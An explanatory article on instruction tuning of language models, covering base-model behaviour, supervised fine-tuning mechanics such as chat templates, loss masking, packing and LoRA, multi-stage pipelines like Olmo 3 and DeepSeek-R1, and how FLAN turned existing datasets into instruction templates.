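# Instruction tuning of large language models and the data mixtures it uses

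## What instruction tuning is and why base models need it

In instruction tuning, developers take a large language model that has learned to continue text and train it further on many pairs of an instruction and a good response, so that it does what a person asks. The pairs cover a wide range of tasks, from translation to meal planning, and developers hope the model will also handle requests unlike any in the training data. They usually draw the pairs from several sources. The data mixture is the set of sources and each one's share of the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the later training of language models, describes instruction tuning as standard practice across many development pipelines.

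### What a base model does

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, while in other languages they tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their university textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve German words of the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

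The model gets its probabilities from pretraining. It predicts the next token at every point in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens. Models acquire a good deal of knowledge this way. For example, a model cannot reliably predict the word after "The square root of 4 is" without having learned some arithmetic. A model with only this training is called a base model.

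Base models sometimes answer questions. If the text so far is "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", "Charles" and then "Darwin" are likely next tokens, because the training text contains many FAQ lists and tables of facts in which an answer follows a question. But in many other documents something else follows a question, and on a worksheet it is most likely to be the next question.

In a well-known example, OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model from 2020, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences and produced more requests of the same sort. In the version printed by The Decoder, a technology news site, these were requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as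 if the request were text on a random webpage. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, answered the same request with a sentence about people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

A base model may also continue a translation request instead of carrying it out. In an earlier draft of the textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a GPT model completes "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." In the lecture slides for Berkeley CS 288 (2026), a model continues a request to translate "The hippopotamus ate my homework" into Chinese with a second request, about a giraffe.

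The same slides show that the base model can translate when the prompt looks like the right kind of document.

### Three ways to get a task done

Suppose someone wants "The dog runs." in French.

The older approach is to train a separate model for each task. For translation, a developer collects many English sentences with their French translations and fine-tunes a pretrained model on them. Fine-tuning means any further training after pretraining. The input is "The dog runs." and the target is "Le chien court." The input doesn't name the task because the model has only one. For classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable, developers often add a small new output layer that can produce only the permitted labels. This approach can work very well where there is enough labelled data, but every task needs a new dataset and another round of training. A model fine-tuned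 to translate into French is no use for classifying film reviews.

Few-shot prompting needs no further training. The user puts a few solved examples into the prompt and leaves the last one unfinished. In the Berkeley slides, two English sentences are each followed by an equals sign and a Chinese translation. The hippopotamus sentence comes third, followed only by an equals sign, so the likely continuation is its translation. One base model can do many tasks this way, but the user has to find examples and write the request as a document. Control also stays coarse, according to the slides. It is hard to show through examples alone that a summary should suit a ten-year-old or fit in a tweet. Zero-shot prompting, which uses no solved examples, could give poor results. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot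 than few-shot on reading comprehension, question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

With instruction tuning, the developer trains one model on many tasks, each stated in ordinary words, and from then on the user just asks. A complete training example, adapted from one that Wei and colleagues give, has these parts:

- Instruction: Please translate this sentence to French.
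- Input: The dog runs.
- Response: Le chien court.

Many datasets combine the instruction and the input into a single prompt. The input can also be empty, as *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) notes in its definition of the task. For example, a question about who wrote a certain novel needs no accompanying text. Instructions can be much more elaborate, with length limits, a persona for the model to adopt, or solved examples.

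The sentence pair is the same one that the specialised translator would have trained on, but the added words "Please translate this sentence to French" identify the task. Training on many such instructions gives the model practice in using the wording of a request to determine the output, so a user can then request something that no dataset covered. Wei and colleagues tested this with their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, on types of task excluded from its training. FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 was a different and larger base model, so FLAN's improvement over its own untuned version on most datasets is cleaner evidence for the effect of instruction tuning.

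The exception was a group of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and pronoun reference, most of them written as unfinished text. FLAN beat its untuned version on only three. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning does not help when the task is already to continue text. This is what one would expect if the base model's problem is recognising a request as a request.

Instruction tuning mainly moves work from the user to the developer. The added work is small compared with training the base model, as FLAN's tuning took less than 2% as many training steps as its pretraining. Few-shot prompting is still useful after tuning, since solved examples in the prompt improved FLAN's results on every group of tasks.

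The change in behaviour appears even when the prompt is not a request. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* reports how Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, responded to the fragment "The president of the United States in 2006 was". A base model would most naturally supply a name and continue the paragraph. Tülu 3 returned a full sentence naming George W. Bush and added that he served two terms, as if answering a question.

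### The training methods and their names

Instruction tuning uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given target responses. Each update raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the target response, given the prompt. The model still predicts the next token, as in pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the method counts as "supervised" because each instruction comes with a correct answer or a suitable response.

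Preference training uses judgements about which of several responses is better. In one of the textbook's examples, the question is whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink, while the rejected answer is more enthusiastic about garlic as an antibiotic. Such judgements are easier to collect than good answers, because a person who could not have written either response may still be able to judge which is better.

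Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of target texts. The model generates a response, the response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict which responses people would prefer, then use its output as the score. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often comes before RLHF.

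Writers define "instruction tuning" differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "instruction fine-tuning" and "supervised fine-tuning" (SFT) interchangeably, and Jurafsky and Martin also give SFT as another name for instruction tuning. *Understanding LLMs* (2024) is more exact and treats instruction tuning as one form of SFT. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned a model only on discharge summaries would be doing SFT but not instruction tuning, because the training data would have no variety of instructions. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that SFT often takes the form of instruction fine-tuning. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2025) use the term most broadly. Their conference tutorial, *Advancing Language Models through Instruction Tuning*, applies it to supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together.

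The broad use of the term "instruction tuning" causes trouble when someone credits a result to it. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) sorts OpenAI's models of the time into those with supervised instruction tuning only, such as text-davinci-002, and those that also had RLHF, such as gpt-3.5-turbo. InstructGPT is in the second group. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred its outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. These figures measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. It is safest to use "SFT" for the method, "instruction tuning" for SFT on many tasks, and "preference training" for the stage that often follows.

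### From multi-task training to ChatGPT

Researchers wanted one model for many language tasks well before the term "instruction tuning" was in use. In the late 2010s, some recast different tasks as questions about a passage. In 2019, Google's T5 treated every task as taking text as input and producing text as output, so a single model could train on datasets that had previously needed different output layers. Wei and colleagues point out that the question-answering work mostly aimed at learning many tasks at once, and that performance on tasks outside the training set was secondary.

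GPT-3 showed that one large model could attempt a great many tasks from a prompt alone. In 2021 several groups combined prompting with fine-tuning. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned a 140-million-parameter model on instructions with solved examples and tested it on new tasks. In September, Wei and colleagues at Google published FLAN and defined "instruction tuning" as fine-tuning on a collection of datasets described through instructions. In October, Sanh and colleagues followed with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model they built from T5 in much the same way.

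OpenAI had been using a different approach, with examples from hired writers and prompts from its own customers. It had given customers an early InstructGPT model by January 2021, and it made InstructGPT the default in its API in January 2022. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which let the general public chat with a model that had the same kind of training.

### Where the examples come from

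FLAN and InstructGPT differed most in their data. FLAN used existing datasets, which researchers had spent years building for tasks such as translation, summarising and question answering. A template, meaning a sentence pattern with gaps, can turn each item into an instruction and a response. For example, a film review labelled "negative" becomes an instruction containing the review and the question "Did the reviewer enjoy the movie?", with the response "no".

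Contractors or volunteers also write examples, supplying the instructions, the responses, or both. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as slow and costly, which is why developers also use one model to write training examples for another. The survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes copying a stronger model's responses from having a model improve on its own earlier outputs. Human and model sources overlap in practice, since some developers have prompted a model with the written guidelines that crowdworkers once followed.

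The choice among these sources affects what the model does well, because a mixture suits the uses its makers had in mind. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections with GPT-3 fine-tuned on responses written by their own contractors. The models trained on the academic data did slightly worse on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Of the customer prompts that OpenAI sorted by type, 45.6% were for free composition and only 3.5% were for classification, which is common in academic datasets. The test favoured the contractors' data because OpenAI had gathered it with those customers in mind.

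The source of the examples also determines whose judgement shapes the responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) also lists the company's customers as an influence. Existing datasets reflect the judgement of whoever chose and labelled the items, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose, and Wei and colleagues warn that biases in those labels can carry over into the tuned model. Model-written examples partly reflect the judgement of the developers of the model that wrote them. Sometimes the group is very small. In Aya, a multilingual collection to which some 3,000 volunteers contributed, Sindhi had one active contributor.

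Instruction data is small compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so even small contributions can matter. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment in which adding 500 examples of safe responses to a large instruction-tuning set made the resulting models substantially less harmful. The small amount of data also limits what contributors can achieve. OpenAI said InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and described the effect as mostly "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. On that account, contributors influence how a model responds far more than what it knows.

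## How the training step is run, and what comes before and after it

A training example might pair a request to translate "The dog runs." into French with the response "Le chien court." Before a model can train on this pair, a program has to turn it into a single sequence of tokens and mark the ones the model should learn to produce.

### The chat template

A language model reads one stream of tokens and has no separate channel for instructions, so developers wrap each part of a conversation in fixed markers, using a pattern called the chat template. In a common design, one marker opens a turn, a word after it names the role (system, user or assistant), and another marker closes the turn. The system turn holds standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The row for the translation example has a user turn containing the instruction and the English sentence, followed by an assistant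 turn containing "Le chien court."

The markers are usually special tokens, single entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary that ordinary text does not produce. The tokenizer of LFM2, Liquid AI's family of small models for phones and laptops, has special tokens for the chat template and for calls to outside tools. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists teaching the chat template as the first goal of post-training.

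Templates are longer for models that use tools. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published every dataset and intermediate version. Their template lists the available tools in the system turn, puts the model's calls between tags in the assistant's turn, and returns the results under a fourth role, the environment.

When people use the finished model, software writes the template up to and including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model ends its answer by generating the closing marker, so that marker has to be among the tokens it is trained to generate.

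### The mask and the loss

The model processes the whole row at once, predicting each token from the ones before it. Pretraining would score all of these predictions, but SFT normally scores only those for the response. The program selects them with a mask, which is a list with a 1 for each token of the assistant's turn and a 0 for every other token. The prompt still matters, because the model predicts the French words from the English ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the mask: training on the prompt wastes learning signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

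The same rule applies to long conversations. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training that keeps the system text and the user's earlier messages as context but computes the loss only on the assistant's turns. If an assistant looks up the weather and then answers, the example keeps both the lookup and its result, so the model trains on the answer with that information in its context.

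The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For a prompt x and a response of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is the mean of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Take "Le", "chien" and "court" as one token each, and leave out the full stop and the closing marker. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, then:

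| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| chien | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| court | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Mean | | 0.768 |

The model computes the probability of "court" with "Le chien" before it, even if it would have written something else there. During SFT the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes.

Next, the program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The strength of the push toward each correct token is one minus the probability the model gave that token, which is 0.75 for "chien", 0.5 for "Le" and 0.2 for "court". After many such updates, French words become more likely after requests for French.

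An update usually draws on many examples at once, so the way their losses are averaged affects how much each example counts. Suppose a batch has one response of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. Averaging over all 1,010 tokens gives the long response 99% of the weight. Averaging within each response first makes the two count equally, but then each token of the short one weighs a hundred times as much as a token of the long one. Han and colleagues recommend dividing by the total number of response tokens, to avoid a bias from length. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which took a small OLMo 2 model through all its later training stages, averaged within each micro-batch, the portion of a batch that the hardware processes at once. A token's weight then depends partly on which other examples are in its micro-batch.

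### Packing several examples into one row

Hardware works fastest on rows of equal length, but examples vary in length. The simple method is to add empty tokens to the shorter examples until they match the longest. With four examples of 50, 120, 200 and 1,000 tokens, the hardware then processes 4,000 positions to train on 1,370 tokens of text. Packing instead joins examples end to end, so all four would fit in a single row of 1,400 positions.

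When training examples are joined in one row, the model can draw on one example while predicting another. For instance, it could use a recipe earlier in the row when predicting an unrelated French translation. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) trained models on Italian medical text with an attention mask that prevents this by restricting each token to attending within its own example. This mask is separate from the loss mask, which determines which predictions count toward the loss.

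Packing saves computing time, but the evidence on quality is mixed. *GenCLS++* (2025) compared training without packing, with plain packing, and with packing plus an attention mask between examples on seven classification datasets. Training without packing did best on five of them. On four of the seven datasets, models trained with plain packing did better than those trained with masked packing when the prompt contained solved examples, and worse when it did not. A likely reason is that unmasked neighbours in a packed sequence resemble solved examples in a prompt. Packing also puts more examples into each update, so the comparison with unpacked training does not isolate the effect of joining them.

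*OpenThoughts* (2025) trained reasoning models on the same data with and without packing. The packed version scored higher on four of seven tests, lower on two and the same on one. Hugging Face had earlier reported that packing hurt performance, and *OpenThoughts* suggests this was because Hugging Face's software had cut long examples into pieces. A response cut in half teaches the model to stop or start in the middle of an argument. The *OpenThoughts* software combined short examples but left long ones whole.

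At the large end, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports rows of 131,072 tokens, with training spread over 256 processors.

### Whether to train on the instructions too

Several groups have tested the convention of masking the prompt. The case for including prompt tokens in the loss is that they carry information about how people phrase tasks, and that training only on responses may lead a model to memorise the style of those responses.

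*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. Prompt tokens and response tokens were given separate weights in the loss, each between 0 and 1. The standard method uses 0 for prompt tokens and 1 for response tokens. The test covered five models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and three datasets, with 35 pairs of weights tried for each combination of model and dataset. The standard weights never gave the best average score over five benchmarks. A weight of 1 for both kinds of token, as in pretraining, was best in one of the fifteen combinations. The best pair beat the standard weights by a relative 6.55% on average.

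That figure overstates what a developer could expect. Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, and the gain could not have been negative because the standard setting was one of the 35. The gain was more than 10% in six combinations and less than 5% in the other nine, and no weights were best in all of them. The results are good evidence that the standard setting has no special advantage, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

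*Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) made a simpler comparison, training one model on 30,000 synthetic examples with and without prompt masking. Masking lowered the average score from 39.4 to 38.7. When English and French were excluded, the average fell from 31.8 to 29.7. A model that has seen little text in a language may benefit from training on the questions as well as the answers.

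Researchers disagree about when training on prompt tokens helps. Chatterjee and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found a benefit mainly where responses were short, which makes sense because one-word answers give the model few tokens to learn from. In their own experiments, however, higher prompt weights did better where responses were long relative to prompts, though that correlation rests on three datasets. Production recipes still mostly mask the prompt.

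### How many passes, and how large a step

An epoch is one pass through the training data. With more passes, the model learns more from each example, but at some point it starts to memorise particular responses. Ettinger and colleagues trained for two epochs to avoid this overfitting, using about 2.3 million examples for their reasoning model. Liquid AI trained LFM2 for three epochs, and OpenAI had earlier used 16 for InstructGPT's SFT stage.

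Small datasets usually get more epochs, or passes through the data. Chatterjee and colleagues used one epoch for a dataset of 150,000 examples, two for 52,000 and five for 1,000. Each update used 64 examples, so five passes over the smallest dataset took about 80 updates, while one pass over the largest took more than 2,300.

Adding epochs repeats all examples equally, though some need less repetition than others. In *SFTMix*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that models overfit most readily to examples on which they are already confident. During training, their method blends these examples with ones on which the model is uncertain, and they report consistent improvements across several model families.

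The learning rate sets how far the parameters move in each update. A rate that is too low leaves the model behaving much like the base model, while one that is too high can overwrite abilities from pretraining. SFT typically uses a much lower rate than pretraining. The peak rate for pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 3 × 10⁻⁴, while LFM2's SFT peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁵ and its preference training at 8 × 10⁻⁷. Most schedules raise the rate gradually at the start and then lower it. LFM2's SFT rate climbed from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to its peak over the first 500 updates and then fell along a curve to 1 × 10⁻⁷.

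Nobody can yet calculate the right learning rate in advance. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT at four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. They compared the results on benchmarks and by informally judging the answers to a set of questions. The final SFT model was a weighted average of the parameters from two runs with different rates. The four runs together took about 4% as many processor-hours as the first and longest phase of pretraining, so a developer with enough computing power to pretrain a model has enough to repeat SFT several times.

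### All the weights, or a small addition

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and the machine has to hold the model, the computed changes and the optimiser's running averages in memory together. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. If W₀ is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, LoRA uses

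W = W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Only B and A change in training. By the formula that Han and colleagues give, the trainable share is r(1/d + 1/k). For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with r = 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

The restriction makes LoRA less effective when there is a lot to learn. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA with the usual small values of r did worse than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics but preserved more of the base model's other abilities. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, provided that every layer had adapters. LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapters' capacity, and it needed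 a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Comparing the two methods at the same rate can therefore make LoRA look worse than it is.

LoRA is a sensible default for a team with one or two processors and tens of thousands of examples. Developers who train a general assistant on millions of examples have more reason to change all the weights.

### How a wrong template or mask shows

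Mistakes in the template or the mask rarely stop a training run. The loss goes down as usual, and the problems appear in the model's output.

If the mask leaves out the closing marker, the model isn't trained to end its turn. It answers the question and keeps going, often with an invented user message and a reply to it, until it reaches the length limit. The same thing happens if the model learned one closing marker and the software that runs it stops only at a different one. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may extend the user's message instead of answering it, much as a base model would.

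Ettinger and colleagues found a related failure when they added instruction data to a late phase of pretraining and formatted it with a chat template's special tokens. The resulting models put these tokens into their answers on ordinary tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 49.43 to 0. It was 46.02 when the same template was written in ordinary text, so the layout caused little of the drop. The damage came from the special tokens, which the model had not seen earlier in pretraining. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring program could not find the answers among the stray tokens, so the zero did not mean that the models could no longer do arithmetic. The team removed the template, separated messages with blank lines, and left the special tokens for SFT.

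The loss curve does not reliably reveal such faults, and its level is also hard to compare between runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* cautions against comparing loss levels across its SFT phases, because each phase changed the sources, the packing and the share of assistant tokens. It is more useful to decode a few finished rows into text before training, highlight the tokens that count toward the loss, and read them.

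### Where the step sits in current pipelines

In the simplest account a base model has seen only general text, and SFT gives it its first instructions. Recent open models no longer fit this account. Olmo 3 went through the following stages:

1. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, scientific PDFs and code.
2. Midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with added mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning.
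3. Training on long documents.
4. SFT.
5. Preference training.
6. Reinforcement learning.

The instruction data in midtraining included part of the FLAN collection and examples from Tülu 3, the institute's earlier instruction-tuning project. A current "base model" may therefore already have been trained on the kind of data that SFT uses. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total amount of text the same. Including the data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. The test removed both kinds of data together, so it doesn't show how much the instruction data contributed.

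Olmo 3's preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. DPO doesn't need a separate model to predict people's preferences. In the last stage, the reward often came from a program that checked a mathematical answer or ran code against tests. For open-ended chat, another language model scored the responses.

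Benchmark results after each stage indicate what it added. These are for Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning:

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions that a program can check (IFEval) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Chat, as judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
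| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |

After SFT, the model followed explicit instructions almost as well as it did at the end of training, and its safety score was at its highest. It gained most of its skill at competition mathematics later. How much each stage contributes depends on the SFT data, though. Olmo 3 Think 32B, whose SFT examples contained long worked reasoning, scored 66.2 on the same competition problems after SFT alone and 78.1 at the end of training.

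The order of the stages also matters. Reinforcement learning helped the Think model more after DPO than directly after SFT. Ettinger and colleagues found that an early 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored higher on average when its SFT started from the Think model's SFT version (47.8) than when it started from the base model (44.5). The Instruct model benefited from this earlier training on long reasoning, although the finished version does not write out long reasoning.

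Preference training can also use responses that no longer help in SFT. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, made Olmo 3 Think worse. Ettinger and colleagues then paired those responses with worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and improved Olmo 3 Think by training it with DPO to prefer the better response in each pair. The contrast between two responses can therefore provide information that the better one alone does not.

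Other developers use different parts of this sequence, though all the recipes described here include SFT. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training Olmo 3's predecessor with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a recipe taken from Tülu 3. LFM2's developers used SFT and preference training, then merged several trained versions, with no reinforcement learning stage. Some open reasoning models used SFT alone. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes two separate reinforcement learning efforts that started from the same SFT model.

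### Whether SFT can be skipped

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without SFT. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes R1-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and used simple rules to reward correct answers and the right format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The responses grew longer, and the model began to recheck its own steps, though DeepSeek had given it no training examples of how to do so.

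Reinforcement learning can work only if the model sometimes succeeds. The family of methods that DeepSeek and the Olmo team used has the model make several attempts at a problem, then compares each attempt's reward with the average. In the Olmo version, if two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more probable. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. SFT raises the chance of early success by training the model on examples of good attempts, though a strong base model can succeed on some problems without it.

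R1-Zero was not a good assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages because the rewards covered only the answer and the format. For DeepSeek-R1, the company restored SFT in two stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it collected about 600,000 good reasoning responses from that model and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, including factual questions and writing, where no simple rule can tell whether an answer is right. It fine-tuned the base model again on the combined set. After a second round of reinforcement learning, R1 reached 79.8% on the same competition.

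For smaller models, SFT also gave much better results than reinforcement learning, but it needed a stronger model to imitate. DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on the competition. The same base model scored 72.6% after SFT on responses from R1, with no reinforcement learning.

It is also hard to know how much SFT a model like R1-Zero skipped. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work on reinforcement learning started from models whose pretraining and midtraining data were secret. If that data contained test questions, even random rewards could seem to improve a model. They also cite work in which correcting the prompt template accounted for more of the improvement than reinforcement learning did. They therefore released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which they trained with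 reinforcement learning directly from a fully documented base model, using problems they had checked for overlap with the earlier data. The base model's midtraining data included instructions and worked reasoning, so a model that skips the SFT stage may still have been trained on such examples.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether SFT or reinforcement learning generalises better. They trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT made it worse. In a navigation task, models learned to follow routes given in compass directions and were then tested on routes that used left and right. SFT cut accuracy per step from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement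 learning raised it to 91.8%. However, the reinforcement learning runs started from a model that had already had some SFT, and attempts to skip SFT failed because the base model did not produce answers in a usable form.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the conclusion. It tested models on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. It attributes much of SFT's failure to training with one fixed instruction. A model that has always seen the king count as 10 can ignore the sentence that states the rule. SFT models trained on varied instructions adapted to new rules. Adding worked reasoning to the training responses helped with harder versions of the tasks, and SFT with both changes matched or beat reinforcement learning.

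Forgetting may be a more lasting difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning damaged a model's earlier abilities less than SFT did for the same gain on a new task. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts and so tends to find a solution close to its existing behaviour, whereas SFT moves the model towards whatever text the developer supplies. In a small experiment, they built SFT targets that stayed as close as possible to the original model's behaviour, and the model trained on them forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

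According to the replies to Chu and colleagues, much of the problem comes from the training examples, which developers can change. If every example in a dataset has the same instruction, a model can fit the data without using the instruction. Instruction tuning usually uses thousands of different instructions, so results from SFT on one narrow task are a poor guide to how well instruction tuning generalises.

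## Turning existing datasets into instructions

By 2021, researchers had published many labelled datasets for language tasks. Most contained only inputs and answers, without instructions telling a model what to do. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN*, Google's announcement of the model, that writing an instruction dataset from scratch would have taken considerable resources. The FLAN team therefore kept the existing data and wrote only the instructions.

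### The FLAN procedure

Wei and colleagues built FLAN in five steps:

1. They took 62 public datasets and sorted them by type of task into twelve clusters, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment.
2. They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Most of the ten state the dataset's own task, but up to three reverse it. With labelled film reviews, for instance, a reversed template asks the model to write a review.
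3. For classification tasks they added the word OPTIONS and a list of the permitted answers to the end of the prompt.
4. A program put each item into one of its dataset's templates, chosen at random.
5. They mixed the datasets, with a cap to stop the largest from dominating, and fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model. Training ran for 30,000 steps and took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips.

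Listing the options in the prompt fixes a problem with scoring. Earlier work compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" and took the higher one as the answer. But a model that favours an affirmative answer may split its probability among "yes", "true", "correct" and "certainly", which can leave "yes" less probable than "no". When the prompt lists the options, the model can put that probability on "yes" instead.

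Templates save a lot of labour. FLAN used up to 30,000 items from each dataset, so 620 short templates could produce up to 1.86 million examples. Training used about 246 million tokens, at 8,192 per step, which is about one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion tokens in LaMDA-PT's pretraining data.

### One item in three templates

Entailment datasets, also called natural language inference datasets, test whether one sentence follows from another. A made-up item might look like this:

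- Premise: The bakery on Mill Street closes at noon on Sundays.
- Hypothesis: The bakery is open on Sunday afternoons.
- Label: 2

A label of 0 means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, 1 that it may or may not be true, and 2 that it contradicts the premise. The first template below comes from the T0 paper, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), with FLAN's list of options added. The other two are illustrations.

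| Template | Prompt | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Question | If "The bakery on Mill Street closes at noon on Sundays" is true, is it also true that "The bakery is open on Sunday afternoons"? OPTIONS: yes, maybe, no | no |
| Same task, new wording | A sign reads: "The bakery on Mill Street closes at noon on Sundays." A friend tells you: "The bakery is open on Sunday afternoons." Does the sign support your friend, contradict your friend, or leave the matter open? OPTIONS: support, contradict, leave open | contradict |
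| Reversed | The bakery on Mill Street closes at noon on Sundays. Write a sentence that cannot be true if this one is. | The bakery is open on Sunday afternoons. |

The same label becomes "no" in one example and "contradict" in another, so the model has to use the wording of the prompt to choose its answer. With the reversed template, the model has to write a whole sentence, which gives it more tokens to learn from than a one-word label does. Many other sentences would have been equally good answers, but training rewards only the one in the dataset.

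### Holding out whole clusters

Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether FLAN could do tasks that were not in its training data. Testing it on a single held-out dataset would be the simplest check, but a weak one, because a model trained on four entailment datasets has had plenty of practice at entailment before it sees a fifth. Bosma and Wei give the same warning about question answering, where training on one dataset may help with another.

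When testing FLAN on a task, Wei and colleagues therefore excluded that task's entire cluster from training. For entailment, they left out all the entailment datasets. They also left out the paraphrase datasets, since judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to judging whether one follows from the other. Each cluster they tested needed its own training run, so the published FLAN scores come from several models.

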